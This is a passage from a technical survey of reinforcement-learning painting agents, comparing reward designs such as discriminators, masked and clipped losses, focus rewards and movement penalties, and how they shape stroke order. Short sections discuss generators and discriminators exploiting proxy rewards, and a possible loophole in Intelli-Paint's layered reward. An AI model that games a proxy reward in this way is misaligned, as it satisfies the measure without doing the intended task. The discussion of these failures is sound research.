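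A discriminator can reward how an image is drawn if its input includes the actions. Before SPIRAL, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used adversarial training to make an agent imitate an expert's states and actions in simulated physical tasks. Their theory uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. No two policies have the same occupancy measure, so an agent that matches the expert's measure exactly must also behave like the expert. In painting, where the state includes the unfinished canvas, the agent would also match the expert's order of strokes. But the method needs recordings of the expert at work, whereas SPIRAL needs only finished images, which many different policies could have produced.

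*Neural Painters* (Nakano, 2019) gives some direct evidence that an adversarial objective does not determine stroke order. Nakano replaced the paint program with a differentiable neural network and trained agents without reinforcement learning, but kept an adversarial loss on the finished image. Each agent used much the same order for every target. For example, one might draw all digits from bottom to top and counter-clockwise, and treat an 8 as a 3 with closed loops.

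Nakano then made one example of each digit by hand and trained an agent to copy its strokes before starting the adversarial training. Afterwards the agent mostly kept to his stroke order, drawing every 0 counter-clockwise and every 1 from top to bottom. The adversarial loss was compatible with both ways of drawing, and the agent's starting point largely determined which it used. His method requires knowing which digit is in the picture, and it works poorly on digits that people write in more than one way, such as a 7 with or without a bar.

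### The identity shortcut

When SPIRAL copies a target, its discriminator can in theory succeed without learning anything about what the picture shows. Mellor and colleagues point out that the two images in a real pair are identical, so the discriminator only has to check whether every pixel matches. This test would give a near-perfect copy and a scribble the same score, leaving the agent nothing to guide it. SPIRAL did learn to copy images, so its discriminator evidently did not work entirely this way. The penalty R probably helped, because it discourages sudden drops in the score when only a few pixels change.

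SPIRAL++ blocks the shortcut with a complement discriminator, which never receives the same part of both images. For each comparison, a mask splits the picture into left and right halves, or top and bottom. The real pair might be the target's right and left halves, and the fake pair would then be the target's right half and the left half of the agent's painting. The discriminator has to determine whether the two halves belong together, which depends on features such as colour, pose and expression.

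Mellor and colleagues found that agents trained this way made copies that resembled the target more in meaning than in pixels. If the person in the photograph had a broad smile, for instance, the painted mouth was open wider. But the complement discriminator lacks some of the information needed to judge a likeness. If the person has a mole on the left cheek, the discriminator may receive the target's left cheek or the agent's, but never both at once, so it cannot check whether the agent copied the mole. A plausible face that fits the other half of the photograph could score as well as a faithful one.

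Discriminators can learn other shortcuts too. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) reports that discriminators in systems inspired by *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* exploit features unrelated to the task, which makes the agents perform worse. The danger grows as an agent improves, because once it does the task much as the expert does, the relevant features no longer distinguish the two and the discriminator increasingly has to rely on irrelevant ones.

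More recent systems use a discriminator to make another reward harder to exploit. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on PickScore, a model that predicts people's preferences between images. They took it as a sign of reward hacking whenever the generator's images scored higher on average than a set of high-quality reference images, and retrained PickScore to tell the two sets apart. Their generator reached almost the same PickScore as one trained without this step (22.78 against 22.82), and expert judges preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons. Training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality relative to the original generator. The reference images came from another image generator, so PickScore was being retrained to favour that generator's output.

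*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) applies the idea to a program that produces chords. It adds a reward of −log(1 − D) to the reward for the musical task. The discriminator scores the chord sequence itself, and D is its estimate that the sequence came from real data. Updating the discriminator together with the program made learning less stable, so the method uses a two-phase update schedule and adapts the discriminator's updates during training.

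### Stroke budgets and abstract faces

When painting faces, SPIRAL wasted many of its 20 strokes, often using the second half of an episode to cover everything it had painted in the first. Mellor and colleagues rewarded each step by how much it improved the discriminator's score. These rewards telescope when γ = 1. This change let them train agents on episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Without the stepwise reward, agents did useful work only in about the last 15 to 60 steps, however long the episode was.

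They trained the agents on photographs of faces and found that the number of steps affected the style more than any other setting. With only 17 steps, one agent drew a large circle for the outline of the face, dots for the eyes, and single lines for the nose and mouth. With 400 or 1,000 steps, the pictures had shading and looked comparatively realistic. (A step is not always a whole stroke, because some versions built up a single curve over several steps.)

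No agent could make anything like a photograph in 17 steps, and the discriminators could always distinguish the drawings from real photographs with high confidence. The agent could still learn, because it only needs some drawings to score higher than others. If two dots in a circle score slightly better than an empty circle, the agent can learn to add the dots. A small number of steps favours strokes that each raise the score a lot, and for faces these seem to include the features people draw first when they have little time.

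Mellor and colleagues attribute the abstract style to the limited brush and short episodes. The reward did not favour line drawings, since the discriminator compared the agent's pictures with photographs. Limits on the agent can therefore produce human-looking drawings even without a reward that encourages them.

These limits were not enough by themselves. With 20 steps, agents trained on L2 distance made copies that were closer to the originals in pixels, but less similar in meaning, than the copies made by agents trained with the complement discriminator. Mellor and colleagues also helped short-episode agents draw finer details, such as eyes and mouths, by changing how they constrained the discriminator. A tighter limit could reduce variety. When agents had only a black brush to imitate colour photographs, many still drew recognisable faces, but each agent produced minor variations on a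 single picture.

The order of drawing depended on the discount factor, γ. The long-episode agents that painted the eyes, nose and mouth early had trained with γ = 0.9 or 0.99. The short-episode agents trained with γ = 1, so they had no incentive to make the face believable early. They often made marks that seemed to spoil the picture at first but turned out to be important for the finished drawing.

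The evidence for this is mainly qualitative. Mellor and colleagues chose which agents to show to illustrate what was possible, and they warn that the settings may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the results. The agents drew other subjects less reliably than faces. When trained on single ImageNet categories, they reproduced rough colours and sometimes a distinctive feature, such as the mast of a catamaran.

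Mellor and colleagues left controlled studies with human viewers to future work. *SEVA* (2023) ran such a study on CLIPasso, a program that adjusts curves until a sketch matches a photograph in CLIP's learned features. The researchers generated 8,192 sketches with 4, 8, 16 or 32 strokes each and asked 1,481 people to recognise the objects. A similar test of SPIRAL++ could show whether its short-episode faces are as easy to recognise as the selected examples suggest.

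It would also need to include the less human-looking styles. One SPIRAL++ agent drew faces using arcs that all started in the same corner of the picture. Agents that trained together with the same brush, number of steps and discriminator also developed visibly different styles, so the limits alone did not determine how an agent drew a face.

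## Content Masked Loss: weighting pixels by what makes a subject recognisable

In *Content Masked Loss*, Schaldenbrand and Oh tried to make a painting agent's subject recognisable earlier. They started from Huang and colleagues' agent, and complained that its strokes often give no clue to the subject until the painting is nearly finished. They kept its networks and stepwise reward, but weighted each pixel's error by how much that pixel seemed to matter for recognising the subject. They could have trained the agent on recordings of human painters instead, but they thought this would take too much work, because the agent would need many recordings of many kinds of painting, and each takes a long time to make.

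### Blocking in with a robot's brush

Schaldenbrand and Oh modelled their approach on blocking in, a common way to begin an oil painting. Scott describes it in *Blocking In*, the online lesson they cite, as laying down the general colours and shapes, usually with very large brushes and thinned paint, without worrying about details. The result is roughly what you would see if you squinted at the scene. One consequence is that a viewer can recognise the subject early, and Schaldenbrand and Oh made this their goal. But an agent could reach that goal without blocking in, for instance by starting with a pair of eyes on an otherwise empty canvas.

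Huang and colleagues' agent sometimes used strokes more than half as wide as the canvas. Schaldenbrand and Oh also wanted strokes that a real brush could make, and argued that nobody can judge whether a plan is human-like if no brush could carry it out. They had a small robot arm, a TinkerKit Braccio, with one brush, water and a towel for cleaning it, and ten colours of acrylic that a person mixed. The simulated strokes are limited to match this equipment. Their width is 5% of the canvas, like the robot's brush, the paint is opaque like acrylic, and no stroke is longer than half the width of the canvas, because a brush holds only so much paint.

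One stroke can therefore cover only about 2.5% of the canvas (0.05 × 0.5), and filling the canvas takes about 40 strokes even if none overlap. The agent has to leave part of the picture blank during the first few dozen strokes, so where it starts strongly affects whether anyone can tell what it is painting.

### The six losses

The reward for each stroke is again the resulting fall in the loss L, averaged over all pixels. Schaldenbrand and Oh tried six versions of L, in which c is the canvas and y is the target photograph:

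| Loss | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 1 − D(c, y) | How easily a trained network can tell the canvas from the target |
| L2 | (c − y)² | Squared difference between pixels |
| Feature distance | (VGG(c) − VGG(y))² | Squared difference between learned features |
| Masked L2 | (c − y)² × M(y) | Squared difference, weighted by importance |
| Clipped L1 | min(\|c − y\|, λ) | Absolute difference, up to a maximum of λ |
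| Masked clipped L1 | min(\|c − y\|, λ) × M(y) | Clipped difference, weighted by importance |

VGG(c) and VGG(y) are the activations of VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. M(y) is the importance mask, which gives each pixel of the target a weight between 0 and 1.

To make the mask, Schaldenbrand and Oh pass the photograph through VGG-16 and stop at layer 17 of 31. This produces a stack of maps, called channels, each showing where the network has responded to some pattern. They average the channels into one map and rescale it so its lowest value is 0 and highest is 1. By this depth, VGG-16 has halved the width and height of its maps three times. A photograph of 128 by 128 pixels would give a grid of 16 by 16 cells, so the mask can mark the area around an eye but not the eye's outline.

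Schaldenbrand and Oh chose layer 17 after training agents with masks from various layers. Early layers detect edges and textures, and their masks made the agent concentrate on the face in general. Later layers detect larger features, such as eyes and mouths, and the researchers thought agents trained with these masks painted in a more human way. The finished paintings looked much alike whichever layer they used, so they settled on one in between.

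Schaldenbrand and Oh found that VGG-16's features happened to correlate with facial features, and relied on that instead of labelling the eyes by hand. Averaging the channels discards information about which pattern caused the response, so a strongly patterned curtain behind the sitter could also receive a high weight.

### How the mask changes the order

Take the grey picture of sky, coat and eyes from the discussion of discounting, and suppose the mask gives the sky a weight of 0.1, the coat 0.3 and the eyes 1.0:

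| Region | Squared error on the blank canvas | Mask weight | Masked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 6.30 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Coat | 9.36 | 0.3 | 2.81 |
| Eyes | 3.24 | 1.0 | 3.24 |

Under plain L2, the best order at γ = 0.9 was coat, sky, eyes. With the mask, it is eyes, coat, sky, because the eyes now account for the largest error even though they cover only 4 of the 100 pixels.

A region's area still matters. The coat's squared error is about 2.9 times that of the eyes, so the agent does best to start with the eyes only if their weight is more than about 2.9 times the coat's. If the coat's weight were 0.4 instead of 0.3, its masked error would be 3.74 and the agent would again do best to start with the coat.

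The mask also affects the order only when later rewards are discounted. Because the mask stays the same throughout the painting, the masked losses cancel at γ = 1 just as the plain ones do, and all six orders in the example earn 6.68. The strong discount that made Huang and colleagues' agent short-sighted is therefore also what allows a mask to affect the order.

At γ = 0.9, starting with the eyes earns the most reward, 6.28. A painter who blocks in the picture, as Scott teaches, would paint the sky and coat first and leave the eyes for later, which earns 5.78 or 6.00 depending on which of those comes first. Schaldenbrand and Oh explain on their code page that the agent receives the most reward for painting regions with important features "such as eyes, mouths, edges", which are the details that Scott tells beginners to put off. The contrast is less stark in practice, because the brush is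 too thick for details, and a dark smudge where the eye should be is close to what a squinting painter would see.

### Why the feature reward produced blank canvases

Schaldenbrand and Oh also tried using VGG-16 to compare the canvas and the photograph directly, instead of using it to weight pixel errors, but the agent learned to leave the canvas blank with every setting they tried. For this comparison they used the feature distance in the table, a simpler relative of LPIPS. They reasoned that if the two images produce similar features in a network that recognises objects, both should be recognisable as the same object.

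VGG-16's features appeared random for a white canvas with a few thick strokes. The Content Masked Loss paper attributes this to the network's training on photographs, which look nothing like such a canvas. Even when a painting closely resembled the target photograph to the eye, the researchers could not interpret its features, although those of the photograph itself made sense.

This explains why the reward was uninformative, but not quite why the agent painted nothing. A little algebra suggests a reason. Let t be the list of the target's features and r the list for the canvas. The squared distance between them is

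‖r − t‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖t‖² − 2(r · t).

Suppose a blank canvas produces almost no response, so its distance from the target is about ‖t‖². A stroke that triggers features unrelated to the target's adds ‖r‖², and the last term, −2r · t, does not offset it, so the distance grows and the agent receives a negative reward. The reward is positive only if the canvas's features match the target's well enough for r · t to exceed half of ‖r‖². If hardly any first stroke does this, the agent does best to paint white on white, which changes nothing and earns zero. VGG-16's real response to a blank canvas is not exactly zero, so this is only a sketch of what may have gone wrong.

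The importance mask avoids the problem because VGG-16 processes only the photograph, which is the type of image it was trained on. The canvas is compared with the photograph using ordinary pixel differences. Even the first stroke therefore earns a positive reward if it is correct and falls where the mask's weight is positive. The agent also cannot exploit VGG-16's faults while it paints, because it cannot change the mask's weights.

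However, the mask weights errors only by their location, so two strokes across an eye that leave the same pixel error earn the same reward even if only one looks like an eye. And because the lowest weight is always 0, at least one part of the picture can be any colour without affecting the loss.

Later work used learned features successfully as an objective. *FRIDA* (Schaldenbrand, McCann and Oh, 2022) describes a robot painter that plans all the strokes of a painting together in simulation, adjusting them to bring the picture closer to the target. One of its objectives is the squared difference between the features of the painting and the target in the last convolutional layer of CLIP. In a survey, people compared simulated paintings made with this objective and with plain L2, across six pairs of pictures with ten judgements per pair for each question. They chose the CLIP version 73.3% of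 the time when asked which painting looked most like the target, and 68.3% when asked which better captured the high-level ideas of the scene.

FRIDA always compares a complete plan with the target, never a nearly empty canvas. This fits the explanation that features failed on half-painted canvases. It is not a clean test of that explanation, though, because FRIDA also uses a different network and optimises each painting directly instead of training an agent by reinforcement learning.

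Schaldenbrand and colleagues sort FRIDA's strokes from light to dark, regardless of how much each stroke contributes to recognisability, so that the robot cleans its brush less often and does not drag wet, dark paint into pale areas. In most portraits, this order would put dark eyes near the end. The researchers also acknowledge that the brush limits in the earlier work made it hard for the agent to copy a target accurately.

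### PaintBot's perceptual reward

Others had already tried a reward based on learned features. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *PaintBot*, trained an agent that sees only a small patch of the canvas, 41 pixels square, and the matching patch of the reference picture, both centred on its brush. The reward for step i is

rᵢ = (Lᵢ₋₁ − Lᵢ) / L₀,

where Lᵢ is the loss after that step. Dividing by the starting loss L₀ puts easy and difficult pictures on the same scale. Without discounting, the rewards add up to 1 − L_T/L₀, the share of the original error that the agent has removed, so they are as indifferent to order as Huang and colleagues' rewards.

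Jia and his co-authors used three versions of the loss: L2, a perceptual loss that sums squared differences between the features of a classification network, and one they call L½, which averages the square roots of the absolute differences between pixels. They wanted the perceptual loss and L½ to reward the agent for matching colours and shapes exactly instead of settling for an average colour. Agents trained with L½ tended to follow the boundaries of shapes better, while those trained with L2 matched the average colour better. They illustrate only this comparison, so it is unclear whether PaintBot's perceptual reward worked well or ran into the same trouble as Schaldenbrand and Oh's.

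The result for L½ matches the arithmetic. Suppose one stroke has to cover an area that is half black and half white. Under L2, a grey stroke leaves an average error of 0.25 and a black one leaves 0.5, so the agent does better with grey. Under L½, grey leaves an average error of about 0.71 and black leaves 0.5, so the agent does better with black, which gets half the area exactly right.

PaintBot does work from coarse to fine, but that order comes from how Jia and colleagues run it. They first give the trained agent a low-resolution copy of the reference picture, so that it quickly paints the overall structure, then raise the resolution so that it adds details on top. This procedure is closer to Scott's squint than anything in the reward is. Within each scale, the program starts each run of brush movements at a random point and continues until the agent predicts no further gain. A picture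 of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes about 60,000 actions, and a viewer would see patches appear in no meaningful order.

Jia and colleagues also describe unnatural strokes that cross the edges of shapes or change colour partway. They point out that nothing in the setup penalises the agent for changing its colour, angle or width within a stroke. None of their three losses could do so, because each only compares the picture with the reference.

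### Dark paint on a white canvas

Schaldenbrand and Oh suspected that the agent's bias towards dark paint on a white canvas could hide the effect of their mask. Suppose white is 1, mid-grey is 0.5 and black is 0. These are the rewards for painting a single pixel correctly:

| Loss | Black pixel | Mid-grey pixel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 to 1 |
| L1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 |
| L1 clipped at λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |

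Squaring exaggerates large errors, so replacing L2 with L1 halves the advantage of black. Clipping removes the rest of it, at least for any colour that differs from white by λ or more. (PaintBot's L½ would have a similar though weaker effect, with a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.)

Portraits often have dark hair or a dark background, either of which can outweigh the face even after masking. Suppose 20 pixels of black hair have a mask weight of 0.2, and 8 pixels of mid-grey shading around the nose and mouth have a weight of 1. Under masked L2, the hair counts for 20 × 1 × 0.2 = 4 and the shading for 8 × 0.25 × 1 = 2, so the hair takes priority. With clipping at 0.5, the hair counts for 2 and the shading for 4, so the shading takes priority.

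But clipping doesn't always help the features that people look for. In the picture of sky, coat and eyes, the eyes came first partly because they were nearly black. With clipping at 0.5 and the same mask weights, the errors are 3.9 for the coat, 2.1 for the sky and 2.0 for the eyes, so the eyes go back to last place. Whether clipping helps the face depends on whether the darkest parts of the picture are in the face or in its surroundings.

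Clipping also changes which colours earn a reward. If the target is black and λ is 0.5, a mid-grey stroke reduces the actual error from 1 to 0.5, but the clipped error is 0.5 both before and after, so the stroke earns nothing. The agent has to get within λ of the right value before it receives any reward. As with L½, this discourages averaging. On the area that is half black and half white, a black stroke would leave an average clipped error of 0.25, and a grey one 0.5. A low λ would make learning harder, though, because an agent whose colours are far off can't tell from the reward which way to change them.

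### Finding faces in unfinished paintings

Schaldenbrand and Oh dropped the feature distance and trained one agent with each of the other five losses. They tested all five agents on portraits from CelebA.

In the first test, each agent painted 2,000 portraits that it had not trained on, and FaceNet, a face-recognition network used here as a face detector, checked the canvas after every stroke. Between about 50 and 200 strokes, adding the mask generally increased the share of paintings in which FaceNet found a face. The effect on L2 was weak, and masked clipped L1 produced the most detectable faces. FaceNet is an imperfect measure of what people would recognise because, as Schaldenbrand and Oh point out, networks of this kind rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. VGG-16, which supplies the mask, is also such a network, so some of the improvement might reflect cues that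 both networks respond to and people do not.

They therefore also recruited 332 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used 400 images and showed the workers canvases after 10, 30, 100, 200 and 750 strokes. For each question, four workers saw the paintings by all five agents and picked the one that looked most like a face. Adding the mask to clipped L1 made the paintings look more like faces between 30 and 200 strokes. Adding it to L2 made no significant difference, which Schaldenbrand and Oh attribute to the bias towards dark paint. Their explanation agrees with the arithmetic for dark hair, but they did not measure how much of the L2 agent's early work went into dark areas.

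The people and the detector agreed about which agent did best, so the improvement is unlikely to be only a quirk of the networks. The stroke counts are also plausible, because at least three-quarters of the canvas is still white after 10 strokes, and every agent has had time to paint everything after 750.

The survey cannot show how much sooner people would recognise a face. Workers had to choose one of five canvases even if none looked like a face, and the winner may have been only slightly better than the rest. Schaldenbrand and Oh write in their introduction that the subject was apparent "far earlier" to the workers, but the workers never reported when they first saw a face. The detector came closer to measuring this, since it gave a yes or no after each stroke.

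The finished paintings also had to remain as good as before. Schaldenbrand and Oh used two automatic measures to compare them. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a network's features for the paintings with those for the photographs, and is lower when the two sets are more alike. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the set. Schaldenbrand and Oh warn that this score can be misleading for images unlike those in ImageNet, the dataset used to train the classifier.

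| Loss | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 240.05 ± 0.43 | 3.05 ± 0.08 |
| L2 | 241.02 ± 0.24 | 3.05 ± 0.14 |
| Masked L2 | 242.67 ± 0.24 | 3.01 ± 0.04 |
| Clipped L1 | 241.58 ± 0.14 | 3.45 ± 0.09 |
| Masked clipped L1 | 243.13 ± 0.20 | 3.47 ± 0.05 |

No agent was clearly best on both measures, and Schaldenbrand and Oh conclude that the loss had no significant effect on the quality of the final painting. The mask may have done slight harm, since adding it made the FID worse in both cases, by 1.65 for L2 and 1.55 for clipped L1. These differences are several times the stated uncertainty but less than 1% of the total. An agent trained with less weight on the background should copy it a little less well. The higher Inception Scores come from clipping, since the mask barely changes them. All the FIDs are very high because paintings made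 with a thick brush look so unlike photographs, and this large difference may make the measure less sensitive to smaller ones.

### Recognisable early, or painted like a person?

Schaldenbrand and Oh call their planning "human-like" in the paper's title, but neither test compared the agents with human painters. They used early recognisability as a proxy for human-likeness, and the survey used resemblance to a face as a proxy for recognisability. Both proxies are incomplete. A painter who blocks in the background and clothes first, for example, might well score lower than their agent after 30 strokes, when the canvas shows two large patches of colour and no face.

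The subject was also always a face. An agent trained only on portraits has to bring out the same few features every time, and the workers knew in advance what to look for. With a landscape or a street scene, it is less obvious which pixels make the subject recognisable, and the average activation of VGG-16 might not identify them.

*Game of Sketches* (2018) offers a more demanding way to measure recognisability. People watched drawings from an existing collection of human sketches appear one stroke at a time. After each stroke they could guess the object or, if they were not confident, ask for the next stroke, and they learned the answer only at the end. This records when each person first names the object, without telling them what it might be. The same procedure would work for painting agents, and it would show how many fewer strokes viewers need to recognise the subject when the mask is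 used.

Recognisability can also serve as the reward. In *Learning Deep Sketch Abstraction* (2018), an agent goes through an existing sketch and decides which pieces of stroke to keep. In the basic version, it gains 1 point for each piece it skips and loses 5 for each one it keeps. At the end, it gains 100 points if a sketch classifier still identifies the object and loses 100 if not. Keeping 5 pieces and skipping 15 would score 90 if the sketch remained recognisable, while skipping all 20 would score −80 if it did not. Because the classifier works on sketches, the reward does not rely on applying a network trained on photographs to a few lines. The penalty for each kept piece also encourages the agent to keep fewer pieces, whereas the importance mask only changes how much each region counts.

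More recent work shows that sketching videos can score well on recognisability without showing a sensible drawing order. In *VideoSketcher*, Ren, Alaluf and colleagues (2026) adapted a video generator to produce short films of a sketch being drawn, with a language model planning the order of the parts. They used CLIP to measure how recognisable the object was, both in the last frame and as the drawing progressed. When they asked the unadapted generator for a sketching video, CLIP recognised the object in 92% of the final frames, but the frames were nearly identical from beginning to end, so the videos showed no drawing process. A test that rewarded early recognition would give this generator an excellent score.

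CLIP recognised 82% of the sketches generated by VideoSketcher but only 52% of those in QuickDraw, a collection of quick drawings by amateurs, so a higher score doesn't mean a drawing is more like a person's.

Ren and colleagues also trained a version of their program on seven human sketches alone, without the exercises that taught the full version to draw simple shapes in a requested order. CLIP recognised 88% of the sketches-only version's finished drawings, compared with 82% of the full version's. But when a language model judged which version had followed the requested order more closely, it chose the full version 48.3% of the time and the sketches-only version 29.6% of the time. In the remaining cases, neither clearly fitted.

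## Semantic guidance and Intelli-Paint: rewarding regions, layers and movements

An importance mask changes how much each part of a photograph counts, but the agent still has one kind of stroke and one reward. Singh and Zheng found that agents like Huang and colleagues' cope with cropped faces, where one subject fills the picture, but struggle with a bird that is small, off-centre or nearly the same colour as the tree behind it. Like Schaldenbrand and Oh, they started from Huang and colleagues' agent, but they gave it separate strokes for the main object and the background, with a reward for each.

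### Separate strokes for the object and the background

At each step the agent chooses five strokes, three for the object and two for the background. A segmentation network supplies a map S, which gives each pixel of the photograph a probability of belonging to the object. Background strokes add colour only outside the object, and foreground strokes only inside it. The rewards for the step are

background reward = D(y, c′) − D(y, c)

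foreground reward = D(y ⊙ S, c′ ⊙ S) − D(y ⊙ S, c ⊙ S),

where y is the target, c and c′ are the canvas before and after the five strokes, and D is the discriminator's score for the pair. Multiplying by S blacks out everything except the object. Despite its name, the background reward scores the whole picture, so the object counts towards both rewards.

If the bird is small, the blacked-out pictures are almost entirely black, and the discriminator has little to compare. Singh and Zheng therefore added an alignment step. A network predicts a box around the object, and the program enlarges its contents to fill the frame in both the target and the canvas before the discriminator scores them. The enlargement is differentiable, as the training method requires, and the agent can earn about as much foreground reward for painting a bird that covers a twenty-fifth of the photograph as for one that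 covers half.

### A reward for the pixels a classifier relies on

A feature's area still matters within the object. On photographs of birds, Huang and colleagues' agent captured the overall shape and colour but left out or barely indicated eyes, wing texture and neck markings. It practically ignored the red feathers on a pileated woodpecker's head. A bird's eye covers very few pixels, but a viewer would notice if it were missing.

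Singh and Zheng's remedy is the focus reward. They take an expert classifier, such as a network trained to tell 200 species of birds apart, and apply guided backpropagation, which traces the network's response back to the pixels that contributed most to it. The result is a map G. With the target, the canvas and the map all enlarged by the alignment step, the focus loss and the reward are

L = ‖G ⊙ (y − c)‖² / ‖G‖

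focus reward = L before the strokes − L after them,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose the enlarged picture has 10,000 pixels, all equally wrong, and the eye covers 25 of them. The eye accounts for 0.25% of the plain squared error. If G picks out 100 pixels with equal weight and they include the eye, it accounts for 25% of the focus loss.

Singh and Zheng divide by ‖G‖ so that the loss does not depend on how many pixels the map selects, but the printed formula only reduces this dependence. If G selects n pixels and each is off by e, the loss is √n × e², so a map with four times as many pixels has twice the loss. Dividing by ‖G‖² would remove the dependence.

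The importance mask averages a network's general responses to a photograph, whereas the focus map depends on a classifier that identifies the bird species or car model. Singh and Zheng wanted this because the shape of the beak is a key feature of only some birds. But the features that separate two similar sparrows may not be the ones whose absence a viewer would notice in a painting. The focus reward is still a proxy for what people notice, based on a classifier's output instead of a pixel count.

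The total reward for a step is

r = background reward + 2 × foreground reward + 10 × focus reward.

To isolate the focus reward, Singh and Zheng cropped each photograph to the bird, blacked out the background and trained agents with the focus reward weighted at 0, 5 and 10. They judged from sample paintings that wing texture, eyes and red patches near the face became clearer as the weight rose.

They measured the complete system by running a separate segmentation network on finished paintings of birds. It found 45.41% of the bird's pixels in paintings by Huang and colleagues' agent and 69.26% in their own. The overlap between the detected and true regions, as a share of their combined area, rose from 27.21% to 48.15%. Yet the L2 distance over the bird fell only from 8.43 to 7.81, or about 7%. A pixel distance may therefore change little even when the subject becomes much easier to find. Some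 of the gain in detection probably comes from trimming the strokes at the edge of the object, which gives the painted bird a sharp outline regardless of the reward.

Because the division of strokes is fixed, the agent must paint two background strokes at every step even when the background is plain, and these leave small blemishes. In pictures with several vehicles, the agent first paints whichever one has the largest L2 error within its outline, so the order again depends on pixel counts.

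### Does the reward explain the top-down order?

Singh and Zheng's agent paints the outline first in the car paintings, an order they describe as top-down and closer to a human painter's. They attribute this order partly to the expert classifier and partly to the specialised foreground strokes.

Their reward only weakly supports that explanation. S and G stay fixed throughout the painting, so with a fixed discriminator and γ = 1, painting order doesn't affect the total from any of the three parts, just as it doesn't affect the total from Huang and colleagues' reward. With discounting, the focus reward would tend to make the agent paint distinguishing details such as tail-lights earlier, which is the opposite of what the paintings show. A discriminator that compares enlarged cars may have given more weight to their overall shape, but Singh and Zheng did not test which part of the system changed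 the order.

The choice of actions also directly restricts the order of painting. Every group of five strokes contains both kinds, so the object and the background have to develop together. Singh and Zheng later criticised this themselves in the Intelli-Paint paper, which they wrote with two Adobe researchers, arguing that people often paint a basic background first and add the objects on top.

### A background layer with its own reward

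Intelli-Paint divides the episode into two layers. In the first, Singh and colleagues reward the agent only for the background. In the second, they reward it for the whole picture. The layer reward is

r_layer = D(y ⊙ M, c′ ⊙ M) − D(y ⊙ M, c ⊙ M), with M = 1 − S in the first layer and M = 1 in the second.

This change of mask halfway through has an effect that none of the earlier masks had. Take the grey picture of sky, coat and eyes again, and treat the sky as background. Use squared error in place of the discriminator, set γ = 1, and give the first layer one stroke and the second layer two. The total reward depends on which stroke comes first:

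| First stroke | Reward in the first layer | Reward in the second layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 6.30 | 12.60 | 18.90 |
| Eyes | 0 | 15.66 | 15.66 |
| Coat | 0 | 9.54 | 9.54 |

All three sequences end in the same picture, but painting the sky first earns the most reward, even without discounting. The intermediate losses cancel within each layer, but not at the switch between layers, where one mask replaces the other. The total reward therefore depends on the half-finished canvas as well as the finished one.

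The boundary also creates a possible loophole. Errors on the object are not penalised in the first layer, but correcting them is rewarded in the second, so an agent that maximised the total over both layers could gain by first making the object's area as wrong as possible. Singh and colleagues train the layers in consecutive batches, which may prevent the first layer's policy from receiving credit for the second layer's gains. In their examples, the agent instead extends the surroundings into the object's area, painting leaves and branches where the bird will go. The half-finished canvases look natural enough that Singh and colleagues also propose using the method to remove objects from pictures.

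Within the second layer, moving attention windows control where the agent can paint. The agent first chooses a large window by taking a weighted average of the boxes around the objects and a box around the whole canvas. It then chooses a smaller window inside that one, and the program rescales each stroke to fit the smaller window. The smaller window starts at about the size of the large one and shrinks to about a fifth of its width and height by the end. Because the program makes later strokes smaller in this way, the agent doesn't need a reward to paint coarse strokes before fine ones.

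### Penalties for jumping and changing colour

Singh and colleagues also added two penalties that depend on the agent's choices instead of the picture. If g is the position and size of the large window, and k is the stroke's colour as amounts of red, green and blue, the penalties are

r_move = −‖gₜ₊₁ − gₜ‖

r_colour = −‖kₜ₊₁ − kₜ‖.

The first term discourages the agent from switching back and forth between objects, and the second discourages it from changing colour between steps. Suppose the agent has to paint two black strokes and two white ones that do not overlap. Each change between black and white incurs a penalty of √3, or about 1.73. Painting black, black, white, white incurs a total penalty of 1.73, while black, white, black, white incurs 5.20, although the finished picture is the same. Returning to an earlier colour adds a penalty instead of cancelling the previous one, so these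 terms influence the order of strokes at any discount factor. As the theory of reward shaping would predict, the additional reward can change which policy is best, which is its purpose here.

The full reward in layer l is

r(l) = r_layer(l) + 10 × r_focus + η × r_move + λ × r_colour,

where r_focus is Singh and Zheng's focus reward, and η and λ both rise steadily from 0.0001 to 0.1 during training. At the end of training, a change from black to white costs about 0.17. The small initial weights presumably let the agent learn to paint before it has to economise on movement.

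Two parts of this formula conflict. The layer reward does not count the object during the first layer, but the focus reward, as printed, applies in both layers and encourages the agent to paint the object's distinguishing features. The sample paintings still start with the background, so the layer reward may outweigh the focus reward, or the program may handle the focus reward differently from the formula.

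The penalties are proxies too. Singh and colleagues wanted the agent to work through the picture as a person would, and they chose two measurable habits to represent this. An agent could avoid the movement penalty entirely by keeping the large window over the whole canvas, since the penalty does not apply to movements of the smaller window inside it. It could reduce the colour penalty by painting with fewer colours.

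The two habits can also conflict. A painter who mixes a blue and uses it for the sky, the river and a shadow on a coat avoids changing colour but moves all over the canvas. One who finishes the coat first stays in one place but changes colour often. The FRIDA robot paints from light to dark, which keeps the colour penalty low and, for a grey picture, makes the total colour change as small as possible, but the brush may have to jump anywhere on the canvas between strokes. The two weights determine how the agent resolves such conflicts, and Singh and colleagues do not report basing them on measurements of painters.

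Both penalties have a practical justification that does not depend on imitating people. Singh and colleagues point out that a robot paints faster when consecutive strokes are close together and similar in colour. *Latent Painter* (2023), which turns an image generator's intermediate predictions into strokes, describes painters as working this way to save effort, and it penalises brush movement.

### Fewer strokes and better ratings

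After the agent has planned a painting, Intelli-Paint removes strokes that contribute little. It gives each stroke a switch β, which is 1 if the stroke stays and 0 if it goes, and then adjusts the switches and the strokes together to minimise

L2 distance to the target + 0.01 × (number of strokes kept).

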